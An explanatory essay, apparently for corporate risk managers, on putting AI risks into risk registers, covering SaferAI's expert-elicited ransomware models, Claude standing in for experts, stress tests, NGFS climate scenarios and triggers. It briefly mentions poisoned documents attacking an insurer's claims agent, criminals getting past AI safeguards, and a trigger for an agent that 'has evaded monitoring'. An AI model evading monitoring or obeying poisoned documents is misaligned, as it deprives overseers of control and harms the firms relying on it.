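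An outside specialist reviewed each of these starting estimates. To test whether such reviews catch errors, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with their supporting reasoning, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that the reviews catch large errors, although it comes from one reviewer on one occasion.

### From puzzles to probabilities

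The next step is to connect these factors to something measurable about AI. The best evidence would come from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without an AI system, but these are expensive and their results go out of date when a new model is released. SaferAI therefore relies on benchmarks, which are cheap to repeat. It looks for realistic tasks that can be ranked by difficulty and that current models mostly fail. From about two dozen candidates it chose Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Cybench also records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

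Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had already tried this on one step of one scenario. In their pilot, a criminal group attacks a large American company and needs to create malware that works once it is inside. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at 25% without AI. For each of five Cybench puzzles, ranging from easy to hard, the pilot's experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

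The procedure was a version of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the question and answers alone, the group discusses the answers, each expert answers again, and the organisers average the second answers. It resembles the Delphi method, but the experts talk to each other directly. They do this to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. The pilot allowed 15 minutes per puzzle, with only five for discussion.

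Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, seven answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The remaining experts thought that the AI models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. That would multiply the expected loss by between 1.6 and 2.6 if every other factor stayed the same.

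The organisers had split the experts into two groups, and much of that range comes from disagreement between them. These are the groups' final answers for four of the five puzzles.

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals are not very skilled, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real attacks are messier than contest puzzles. By the fourth puzzle, Group A thought AI added about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, while Group B thought it added 8. More precise scores wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups had the same scores and interpreted them differently. Murray and colleagues therefore conclude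 that building more such puzzles won't help much, and they would prefer tests that resemble the real task.

The discussions may also have exaggerated the split, since people who talk only within their own group tend to converge. By the fourth puzzle, Group A had three experts left and Group B had two, so one more sceptic in Group A might have changed the result. Some participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their answer each time.

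### What nine experts and one language model thought

For the later study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on the ransomware model described above, which has ten factors. The modellers chose five levels of AI ability for each factor, so a complete set is 50 estimates, although experts could skip steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Each estimate had four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. A hesitant expert could say "between 20% and 60%, and I'm 70% sure". This format is meant to reduce the overconfidence people tend to show when asked for a range that is 90% certain.

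Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone far from the group's average has some reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

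This takes experts weeks or months for one model, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for such substitutes more generally in *Scalable Delphi*. They say that language models are trained on much of the technical literature and may give useful probabilities if they receive the same evidence as human experts. Fritz also worked on the nine probabilistic models.

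Both the humans and Claude estimated the ransomware model, so it shows how well Claude substituted for them. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when quantities are multiplied. If three are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of what it would otherwise be. In the full model, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total loss could be more than ten times Claude's.

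Claude's personas also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This could mean that they knew better, but it more probably means that five personas played by one model can't be counted as five separate experts. They sometimes estimated a lower risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said it could also solve all the easier ones.

With these caveats, seven of the nine models gave a higher expected loss with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI, and the estimates rose further for an AI that could solve both benchmarks. With the AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose the most for amateur phishing. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attackers, and in others mostly from greater damage or a higher chance of success.

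In the other two models, which covered government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss. Claude suggested that skilled attackers might waste time on unreliable tools. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also noticed a statistical reason. Suppose the estimate without AI is 10 gangs, with extremes of 1 and 40, and Claude estimates that AI would raise it to 11, with extremes of 8 and 14. The best guess has gone up, but the mean has fallen from 13.5 to 11 because Claude was more confident and gave a much lower upper extreme. Overconfident estimates can therefore make AI appear to reduce risk.

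### How wide are the results?

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each draw, the computer picks one expert at random, takes a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. The results of many draws form a distribution of possible expected losses. Multiplying the factors' extreme values instead would exaggerate the range. For example, multiplying the 95th percentiles of 40 gangs and 500 attempts per gang gives 20,000 attempts a year, but if the two factors are independent, both exceed those values in only one draw out of 400.

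The distributions are still very wide, and they get wider as AI becomes more capable. In the human experts' version of the ransomware model, a few very large losses pull the mean, or expected loss, above more than three quarters of the simulated losses. A risk register that records only the expected loss would not show that most simulated losses are smaller, and recording the median instead would leave out most of what the experts were worried about.

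Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the models are better for comparisons, for example to see which step of an attack AI helps most.

SaferAI's loss curve looks similar to the one in the NIST guidance, so a board could confuse them. The NIST curve shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year, while SaferAI's shows uncertainty about the average loss. A firm could be certain that its expected loss is $100,000 a year and still lose nothing in most years and $1 million in a bad one. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, and they suggest modelling rare disasters separately because experts find it hard to account for fat tails when thinking about averages.

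### Putting it in a company's terms

Many companies already use a similar formula for cyber risk. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) multiplies loss event frequency, or how often a loss happens, by loss magnitude, or how much it costs. The frequency is the number of attempts against the company times the share that succeed. SaferAI's attackers and attempts correspond to FAIR's attempts, its chain of steps corresponds to the share that succeed, and its damage corresponds to the loss magnitude.

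The main difference is that SaferAI counts attempts against everyone, while FAIR counts attempts against one company. If the 200 successful attacks a year in the ransomware example were spread evenly over 500,000 suitable firms (an invented number), each firm would have a 0.04% chance of being a victim. The retailer put the chance of a breach at its payroll supplier at 10%, which is 250 times as high. Both figures can be right because the model covers only one kind of gang with one way in, while the retailer was considering every way the supplier could lose its data. The nine models don't add up to a total for cybercrime because each covers such a narrow scenario. The modellers had to narrow the scenarios so that experts could estimate them.

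A company would therefore do better to apply the ratios to its own baseline. Suppose the retailer's 10% comes from one serious attempt a year with a one in ten chance of success. At $1 million per breach, the expected loss is $100,000. If experts think AI will double the attempts and raise the success rate to 15%, the expected loss becomes 2 × 15% × $1 million, or $300,000. The chance of at least one breach in a year rises to about 28%, which raises the likelihood rating from 3 to 4. The retailer had planned to delete old records, which would have brought the supplier's score down to 6 but would now bring it down only to 8, the highest score the board tolerates.

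This is the most direct method so far for turning an AI test result into a number in a risk register. A jump in benchmark scores could also prompt the retailer to reconsider its estimate before any breach happens. But the doubling and the 15% are still opinions, and FAIR would produce an expected loss from them even if they were badly wrong.

### Fifty small guesses or one big one

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that it is worth going through small estimates first. He suggests instead showing cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and asking them directly how much damage it will do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did something similar for biology. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists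 on a troubleshooting test.

Roger worries most about what the formula leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Experts can account for all this when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate one step at a time. Agreement about the individual steps does little to reassure him. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers have already decided by choosing the formula.

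SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may each be picturing a different attack. If experts estimate each step separately, the organisers can at least see whether two of them disagree about the world or have misunderstood the question. A defender also couldn't tell from a total where to spend money. SaferAI points to older research in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, but concedes that this may not hold for its own models. It hasn't compared the two approaches, but would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

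Whether many small estimates are more accurate than one large one depends on how their errors are related. Suppose an expert is typically wrong by 20% on each of ten factors. If the errors go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If the expert overestimates AI in general and is 20% too high every time, the product is more than six times too high. The second case seems realistic because the pilot's groups disagreed about what contest puzzles show about real attacks, which would affect most of the steps. Asking the nine experts for a total at the end would have provided a useful check and added only one question to a very long questionnaire.

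SaferAI accepts part of the criticism in its method paper, acknowledging that modellers who split a step have to name specific routes and so miss some that an expert would have implicitly included in a broader estimate. The modellers therefore stop splitting when they think the extra detail would add more error than it removes.

### Attackers and defenders who react

The model handles one kind of dependence well. It uses the chance of each step given that the attack has got past the one before, so the multiplication still works when a firm with good security is hard to beat at every stage. But it treats the factors as independent of each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of little use to attackers, leaving 10 gangs with a 10% success rate, or very useful, giving 40 gangs with a 30% success rate. Multiplying the average number of gangs, 25, by the average success rate, 20%, gives 5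 successes for each round of attempts. The true average is 6.5, halfway between 1 and 12, so assuming independence understates the expected loss by nearly a quarter.

Drawing all the factors from the same expert's estimates captures a little of how they move together, since an expert who expects many gangs may also expect them to succeed. Statistical methods would capture more, but they need estimates of how strongly the factors are related, which means asking more questions of experts who are already tired.

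These models assume that defenders never react. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for a small firm that takes months to install updates, but less so for a bank, which can use the same AI to find its own weaknesses. The models also assume that criminals have full use of an AI's abilities, either because they get around its safeguards or because they use an AI whose weights are public. If safeguards kept AI from half the criminals, the increase in expected loss could be much smaller. The modellers say they could add a factor for this, but left it out because determined attackers can still get past most safeguards.

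### When the benchmark runs out

Two AI models can get different scores on a benchmark only if at least one of them fails some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving between 55% and 60%. Once a model solves every task, the estimated loss reaches its maximum and can't rise for more capable models. SaferAI chose benchmarks with plenty of room for higher scores, but its "state of the art" results describe the AI of October 2025. A company that consults them in December 2026 should use the results for an AI that has solved both benchmarks, and remember that current models may be even more capable.

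The experts' estimates also depended on the benchmark, rising faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because performance on real flaws is better evidence of what an AI could do in an attack, or because the chosen BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. The modellers also had to use these benchmarks to estimate whether an AI could talk an employee into paying a false invoice, which neither one tests.

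An attack that has never happened is even harder to model. Its starting frequency is zero, so multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. The modellers would have to make up the number of attackers rather than estimate how much AI changes a known number.

### Checking the answer

None of the nine risk models has yet been compared with real losses. Victims often don't report their losses, and criminals don't publish their failures. Even if losses doubled, it would be hard to tell how much was due to AI, because AI models change at the same time as the other factors that affect losses.

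The best argument for the whole project may be that numerical predictions can be proved wrong, unlike vague ones such as "significantly higher". If a model predicts ten times the damage and damage doesn't rise, its makers have to explain why. SaferAI gives one prediction that outsiders could check. Its model predicts that once AI solves all of BountyBench, each gang will make far more ransomware attacks that both steal and lock data, enough for security firms to notice. SaferAI also hopes to publish forecasts of uplift studies before they take place.

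SaferAI sees a precedent in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics attacked its figures, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later began with the sort of small failures that the study had identified as a major source of danger. The method went on to become standard. However, nuclear engineers had some advantages. Reactors of the same design run for decades, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months, and reactor parts don't learn to get around safety measures, as a ransomware gang might.

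### A landlord has no attackers

SaferAI intends its method for the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, but so far has tested it in depth on only one, cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explicitly does not claim that the method applies to "more diffuse risks" that build up over time through a series of effects, and gives labour market disruption as an example.

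That exception is very large for transformative AI, because these effects may matter more to most companies than any single attack. A company could apply the method with some confidence to ransomware, and perhaps to the poisoned documents that threaten the insurer's claims agent, but the method doesn't cover the halving of insurance prices.

The landlord shows why. It could try to write a chain in which tenants adopt AI, need fewer staff, give up their desks and leave the building. But nobody in this chain is making attempts that succeed or fail. The model treats each step as either happening or not, whereas tenants may give up a tenth of their space or nine tenths. The steps also affect one another, since falling rents might attract new tenants and rising unemployment might lead governments to slow AI adoption. The landlord would also need a test score that helps predict demand for offices.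 An AI that passes every accountancy exam might lead firms to leave the building, or it might make accountants so productive that their firms take on more clients and keep the space.

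## What can a company record when it has no usable probability?

The landlord may not be able to forecast demand for offices, but it knows its rents, debts and loan terms, so it can work out what losing many of its tenants would cost without estimating how likely that is. Risk managers have several methods for this, which they have long used for recessions and oil shocks.

### Writing down a few futures

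In scenario analysis, a company picks a decision it has to make and lists the uncertainties that matter most to it. It combines them into a few possible futures, works out how each would affect the business, and asks what it would then wish it had done. It records each scenario with its consequences and possible responses.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that a think tank ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. The five scenarios for 2030 were based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected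 dangers, and asked readers to consider what would follow if each one occurred. The landlord would face risks even if progress stalled, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect years of upheaval as businesses adopt the AI that already exists.

The landlord could consider only two uncertainties: how much office work AI takes over, and whether tenants respond by shrinking or taking on more clients. If AI takes over little work, the second question hardly matters. That leaves three futures, in which tenants want more space, about the same amount, or much less.

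In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that want to build AI as capable as people at most mental work. They selected ten, including the Delphi method and risk matrices, and recommended scenario analysis for finding risks because it works forward from the present. They also warned that these ten techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks.

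People tend to find a scenario more believable when it has more detail, although every added detail makes it less probable. Choosing which scenarios to list also partly serves as a judgment about probability, because the board considers only the futures on the list.

### Assuming the worst and counting the cost

A stress test adds numbers to a scenario. The company assumes that the event has happened, translates it into figures such as sales or interest rates, recalculates its accounts, and compares the loss with the money it holds to absorb losses. Central banks regularly test commercial banks this way. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes one scenario, published in June 2026, in which world trade fractures, inflation soars and the British economy shrinks sharply.

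Suppose the landlord loses a third of its tenants and has to cut the rent by 10% for the rest. Buyers pay about 15 times its buildings' annual income after running costs, and the landlord assumes that multiple would stay the same.

| | Today | After the exodus |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $20 million | $12 million |
| Running costs | $7 million | $7 million |
| Interest | $7 million | $7 million |
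| Left over each year | $6 million | −$2 million |
| Value of the buildings | $195 million | $75 million |
| Debt | $100 million | $100 million |
| Owners' equity (value minus debt) | $95 million | −$25 million |

The stress loss is $120 million, the fall in the value of the buildings. The landlord's $10 million in cash would cover the yearly shortfall for five years, but the bank would probably refuse to renew the loans long before then, because the buildings would be worth less than the debt. A finance chief who looked only at cash might therefore wait too long.

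Even this may be too mild, because buyers would probably pay less than 15 times earnings for offices in a city that was losing its tenants. Credit could be scarce at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, links the rapid growth of AI financing to deeper connections across the financial system, which make trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. A stress test that changes only one thing at a time would miss these combined effects.

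### Starting from bankruptcy

In a reverse stress test, the company defines what would count as failure, calculates how bad conditions would have to get for it to fail, and then asks what could cause those conditions. British regulators began requiring banks and insurers to do this after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose the landlord's bank can demand its money back if the debt exceeds 65% of the buildings' value. With $100 million of debt, that happens if the value falls below about $154 million. At 15 times earnings, the buildings reach that value when yearly rent falls 14%, to about $17.3 million. The landlord had been worrying about losing a third of its tenants, but a loss less than half that size would let the bank demand repayment.

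The finance chief can now list what might reduce rental income by 14%, including AI, a recession, a cheaper building across the street and the departure of the largest tenant. The landlord can see that its margin is thin without estimating how likely each one is. If the owners put in $30 million to repay debt, rental income could fall by 29% before the landlord reached the limit.

The method finds only the kinds of failure that someone thinks to define. A landlord that defined failure as running out of cash would have reached a much more reassuring answer, because its rent could fall 30% before it began to draw on its reserve.

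### Choosing an action that does tolerably well

The landlord still has to decide whether to put in the $30 million. Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped develop robust decision making for deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities. An analyst lists possible actions and uses a computer to test each one against hundreds or thousands of futures. The analyst then looks for the conditions in which a promising action fails, changes the action to cope with them, and tests it again. The analyst ends up with a short list of actions and a description of the circumstances in which each would go badly.

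The table illustrates the idea with the landlord's three futures. Its figures are invented gains and losses over ten years, in millions of dollars. An action's "regret" in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result available in that future. The last column gives each action's largest regret.

| Action | Tenants want more space | Little change | Exodus | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
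| Buy another office building | +60 | +10 | −160 | 110 |
| Change nothing | +40 | 0 | −120 | 70 |
| Repay $30 million of debt and plan to convert two buildings | +25 | −5 | −75 | 35 |
| Convert most buildings to flats now | −40 | −30 | −50 | 100 |

Repaying debt and planning conversions has the lowest maximum regret of the options, although it is not the best action in any of the three futures. It would appeal to a landlord that mainly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake.

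The landlord can still use probability at the end, as a threshold, much as it did when it had only a range of probabilities. The cautious plan does better on average than changing nothing if the chance of an exodus is above 25%, and worse if it is below 10%. Between those figures, which plan does better depends on how likely the other two futures are.

The result depends on which futures and actions go into the table. Someone who wanted to buy the extra building could call the exodus far-fetched and leave it out, which would have the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Testing thousands of futures makes it harder to omit one by accident, but the computer still varies only the factors the analyst chose.

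### What central banks did about climate change

Climate change gave banks a similar problem. The danger was decades away, loan records contained little information about it, and no one could give a reliable probability for what governments would do. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 2017, responded by writing a shared set of scenarios.

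The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) included three climate scenarios in its first set. In the orderly scenario, governments cut emissions early. In the disorderly one, they act late and suddenly. In the "hot house world", they do too little and the planet heats up. The NGFS assigned no probabilities to these scenarios. NGFS (2025) describes its scenarios as plausible pathways and says that they "are not forecasts".

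The NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) sets out four steps. A user decides what the exercise is for and which exposures matter, chooses scenarios, estimates the economic and financial effects, and communicates and uses the results. Estimating the effects is the hardest step, and the NGFS does part of it by publishing figures as well as narratives. According to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS short-term scenarios for central banks and supervisors*, a late and abrupt transition would cut world output by 1.3% a year, raise unemployment by 1.3 percentage points, and raise electricity suppliers' chance of default by more than 10 points.

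A bank can put such figures straight into its accounts. If it has lent $1 billion to electricity suppliers and usually loses 40% of a loan that defaults, a rise of 10 percentage points in their probability of default adds $40 million to its expected loss. This calculation uses the probability of default once the scenario has happened, so the bank doesn't have to estimate how likely the scenario is.

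Central banks or regulators in the UK, the euro area, Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan have used NGFS scenarios in stress tests, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*. The Bank of England ran its exercise in 2021 with the largest British banks and insurers, which estimated their losses over 30 years. In 2022, it reported that climate risks could reduce these firms' annual profits by around 10% to 15% on average. Every firm started from the same assumptions, so the Bank could compare their estimates. It did not use the results to set capital requirements.

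### What went wrong with the climate scenarios

Those shared assumptions also proved to be the main weakness. In November 2024 the NGFS adopted a new estimate of how much warming damages the economy, from a paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz in *Nature*. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* gives the result as a loss of 15% of world output by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30% by 2100 with 3°C, three times the earlier figures. Critics then found that the paper's results changed a good deal if they removed just Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. They also thought the paper understated its uncertainty. *Nature* retracted it on December 3, 2025.

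Any bank that had used those damage figures now had a loss estimate based on a discredited paper, and so did its competitors. If each bank had made its own guess, some of the errors might have cancelled out. The NGFS pointed out that its short-term scenarios did not use the paper. It planned a new method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

Other critics think the scenarios were always too mild. Carbon Tracker objects that even the tripled damages are subtracted from strong economic growth, so the world still gets much richer in the hottest scenario. The NGFS cautions that its scenarios may not capture the worst possibilities, such as climate tipping points. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report on damage estimates, says that estimates for 3°C of warming can differ by a factor of fourteen and that more data alone would not resolve the disagreement.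 The report recommends publishing ranges, such as a loss of 44% to 88%.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* replies that a dispute over the true damage figure does not make the threat go away, which is fair. But the dispute also shows that when a company leaves out the likelihood to avoid uncertainty, much of that uncertainty moves into the size of the loss. Climate economists at least had records of past temperatures and harvests to argue over, while nobody has comparable records of what happens to rents when AI can do most office work.

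### The official AI scenarios so far

As of early December 2026, no financial regulator appears to have published an AI equivalent of the NGFS climate scenarios, with figures for output, unemployment and defaults that companies could use in their accounts. Several regulators were working on parts of one.

The Bank of England has done the most public work on AI scenarios. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to simulate an AI shock that destroys jobs and businesses. After a parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden, a deputy governor, confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was analysing scenarios to inform its wider stress testing. Breeden also mentioned two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios that a joint group of authorities and financial firms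 had already published, in which attackers use new AI technologies. A bank can test its defences with these two scenarios, but they don't cover what AI might do to the economy.

The Bank's current exercise on private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). That tests what happens if AI disappoints, but the landlord is worried that AI will succeed. In October the Bank was discussing whether to make AI a subject of its next system-wide exercise. For cyberattacks, it has committed to including threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports.

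Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun using economic models to generate AI scenarios. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and added that the most accurate one was probably missing (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He outlined a boom with widely shared gains, a rise in unemployment from automation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes a fourth, in which returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. A company could borrow these scenarios as headings, but the speech gave no path for rents or wages.

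Governments have published scenarios for how AI might develop. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science wrote five for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it disappoints. The Canadian workshop's overview describes economic effects in phrases such as "rapid growth". The landlord could start from any of these, but it would have to supply its own numbers, and its bank might well choose different ones.

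### Filling in the register

A stress test estimates a loss without a likelihood, and most risk registers have no place for that. The simplest solution is to add fields. Koessler and Schuett describe a version of the risk matrix that keeps consequences but replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever the event would hit. A company could go a little further and record four things separately. The insurer in this example has $300 million in capital.

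| Field | Landlord: a third of tenants leave | Insurer: the claims agent's AI model becomes unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $120 million, or 126% of equity | $4 million a month, or about 1% of capital |
| Speed of onset | One to two years | One day |
| Preparedness | Low: a 14% fall in rent breaches the loan terms, and no conversion plans exist | Medium: staff can settle 40% of claims by hand, but nobody has tested a second model |
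| Strength of evidence | Weak: a plausible argument with no precedent | Strong: the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models in June 2026 |
| Likelihood | Not estimated | Not estimated |

When a company has no usable probability, recording "not estimated" is better than leaving a blank, which looks like an oversight, and much better than entering a likelihood score of 3. Strength of evidence is easy to mistake for likelihood, but a company can have excellent evidence that an event is rare.

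Other fields may be worth adding. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes AI risks by features such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it spreads to outsiders, and notes that the EU's code of practice considers how fast a harm develops, whether it cascades and how hard it is to reverse. The landlord might want a field for reversibility, because it can refill an empty floor but cannot easily turn flats back into offices. The company should not rate each field from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, since that would produce another false number.

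Some risks are too vague even for a stress test. The insurer may suspect that customers' AI agents will one day compare policies every night and switch constantly, but have no idea what that would cost. It can put this risk on a watch list for emerging risks, as reinsurers have done for years. Each entry needs a sentence on why the risk matters, a person who follows it, and a condition for moving it to the main register. It also needs a date on which the company must promote, renew or drop it, so that it doesn't stay on the list without anyone acting on it.

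### Three triggers

A company that cannot say how likely an event is can still decide in advance what it would do at the first signs of it. It picks a key risk indicator, sets the level that triggers a response, and decides what the response will be and who is responsible for it. COSO's recent guidance recommends triggers for business decisions in general. The examples below show what they might look like for AI.

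| Company | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Tenants who pay 7% of the rent give notice or ask for less space within six months | Stop taking out new loans, and apply for permission to convert the first building |
| Insurer (prices) | A competitor holds its prices 15% below the insurer's for two quarters after automating its claims | Within 30 days, show the board a stress test in which premiums halve |
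| Insurer (claims agent) | The developer replaces the agent's model, or reports that it has evaded monitoring | The same day, cut the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $500 until staff have retested it |

The landlord's 7% is half of the 14% that would breach the loan terms in its reverse stress test, which leaves some time to act. A lower level would give more warning but also more false alarms, which is why the first action should be cheap and easy to undo. For example, applying for permission to convert a building costs little if the tenants stay after all.

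An annual check is too slow for an indicator of AI's abilities. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, says that the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. Breeden admitted that progress in the spring of 2026 had surprised the Bank of England and said to expect more. Companies have fewer people watching AI than a central bank does, so they should probably expect even more surprises.

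### Will anyone pay for an unscored risk?

Risk managers who prefer scores object that most companies set budgets by ranking risks. If the insurer has 40 scored risks and money for the top ten, the two entries marked "not estimated" will get no funding. A rough score would at least let the company rank them against the others. Koessler and Schuett gave this view some support in 2023, when they "strongly recommended" risk matrices because these allow comparison and prioritisation, but only "recommended" scenario analysis. They also urged AI companies to set up processes to ensure that risk assessments influence decisions, which suggests they did not expect this to happen automatically.

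A company can compare a stress loss directly with its capital. The landlord's $120 million stress loss exceeds its equity of $95 million, which a board can understand without a score out of 25. Bank regulators already work this way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) concluded from that year's stress test that British banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions became much worse than expected. The test assessed whether the banks had enough capital for a particular disaster, and the result did not depend on how likely that disaster was.

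But the comparison can't fully replace a ranking, because every company could be bankrupted by some scenario, whether it involves AI or an asteroid. Regulators address this by testing "severe but plausible" events, and deciding which events are plausible requires a rough judgement of probability.

A board could set aside part of its risk budget for unscored entries whose stress loss exceeds, say, a quarter of capital, and spend it where each dollar removes the most stress loss. In the landlord's table, repaying debt and planning conversions reduces the loss in an exodus by $45 million and gives up $5 million to $15 million in the other two futures, or $3 to $9 saved for every dollar given up. A flood barrier that saved $20 for every dollar would look like a better purchase, but not for a building on a hill, where a flood is unlikely.

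## How far do the methods disagree about the same scenario?

The landlord had no probability to enter, but other companies will have several from experts who disagree. The companies' results depend heavily on how they use those probabilities. The following case and all the company's figures are invented.

A payments company has $500 million of capital. Its risk manager worries that an AI-driven attack or fault could stop the networks that carry its payments for several weeks, which would wipe the company out. Three experts put the chance of this within a year at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. That is a hundredfold spread, and the two groups in the follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament were even further apart, at 167-fold. Experts' estimates tend to be closer in ratio for more likely events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey about whether AI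 would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, in which a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% thought a one-day outage at their country's biggest payment provider would put financial stability in significant or critical danger.

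### Three scores and a fraud

The company uses the retailer's likelihood bands, which start at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Its impact bands are larger than the retailer's: an impact score of 2 covers losses from $1 million to $10 million, and a 5 covers anything above $200 million. The company's register also includes routine fraud, which it expects to suffer in most years.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
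|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network failure, low expert | 0.1% | 1 × 5 | 5 | $0.5 million |
| Network failure, middle expert | 1% | 2 × 5 | 10 | $5 million |
| Network failure, high expert | 10% | 3 × 5 | 15 | $50 million |
| Routine fraud ($3 million) | 60% | 5 × 2 | 10 | $1.8 million |

Between the low expert and the high one, the expected loss rises a hundredfold and the score only triples. If the board believes the middle expert, the network failure ties with routine fraud, although its expected loss is nearly three times as large and the fraud could never bankrupt the company. The tie is also fragile. If the middle expert had said 0.9%, the score would have been 5, half that of the fraud. (The wider bands of the probabilistic framework would put all three estimates somewhere between 3 and 5 out of 9, counting only the company's own loss.)

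### What an average assumes

The risk manager could combine the three opinions. Their arithmetic mean is 3.7%, which gives an expected loss of $18.5 million. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 1%, which gives $5 million. Both probabilities fall in the second likelihood band, so the score is 10 either way, and a board that sees only the score won't know that the risk manager chose between two means.

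Which mean is right depends on how the experts' opinions are related, according to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. A geometric mean suits experts who are all reporting on the same evidence. (Strictly, it should use odds instead of probabilities, but that changes the answer here only from 1% to 1.03%.)

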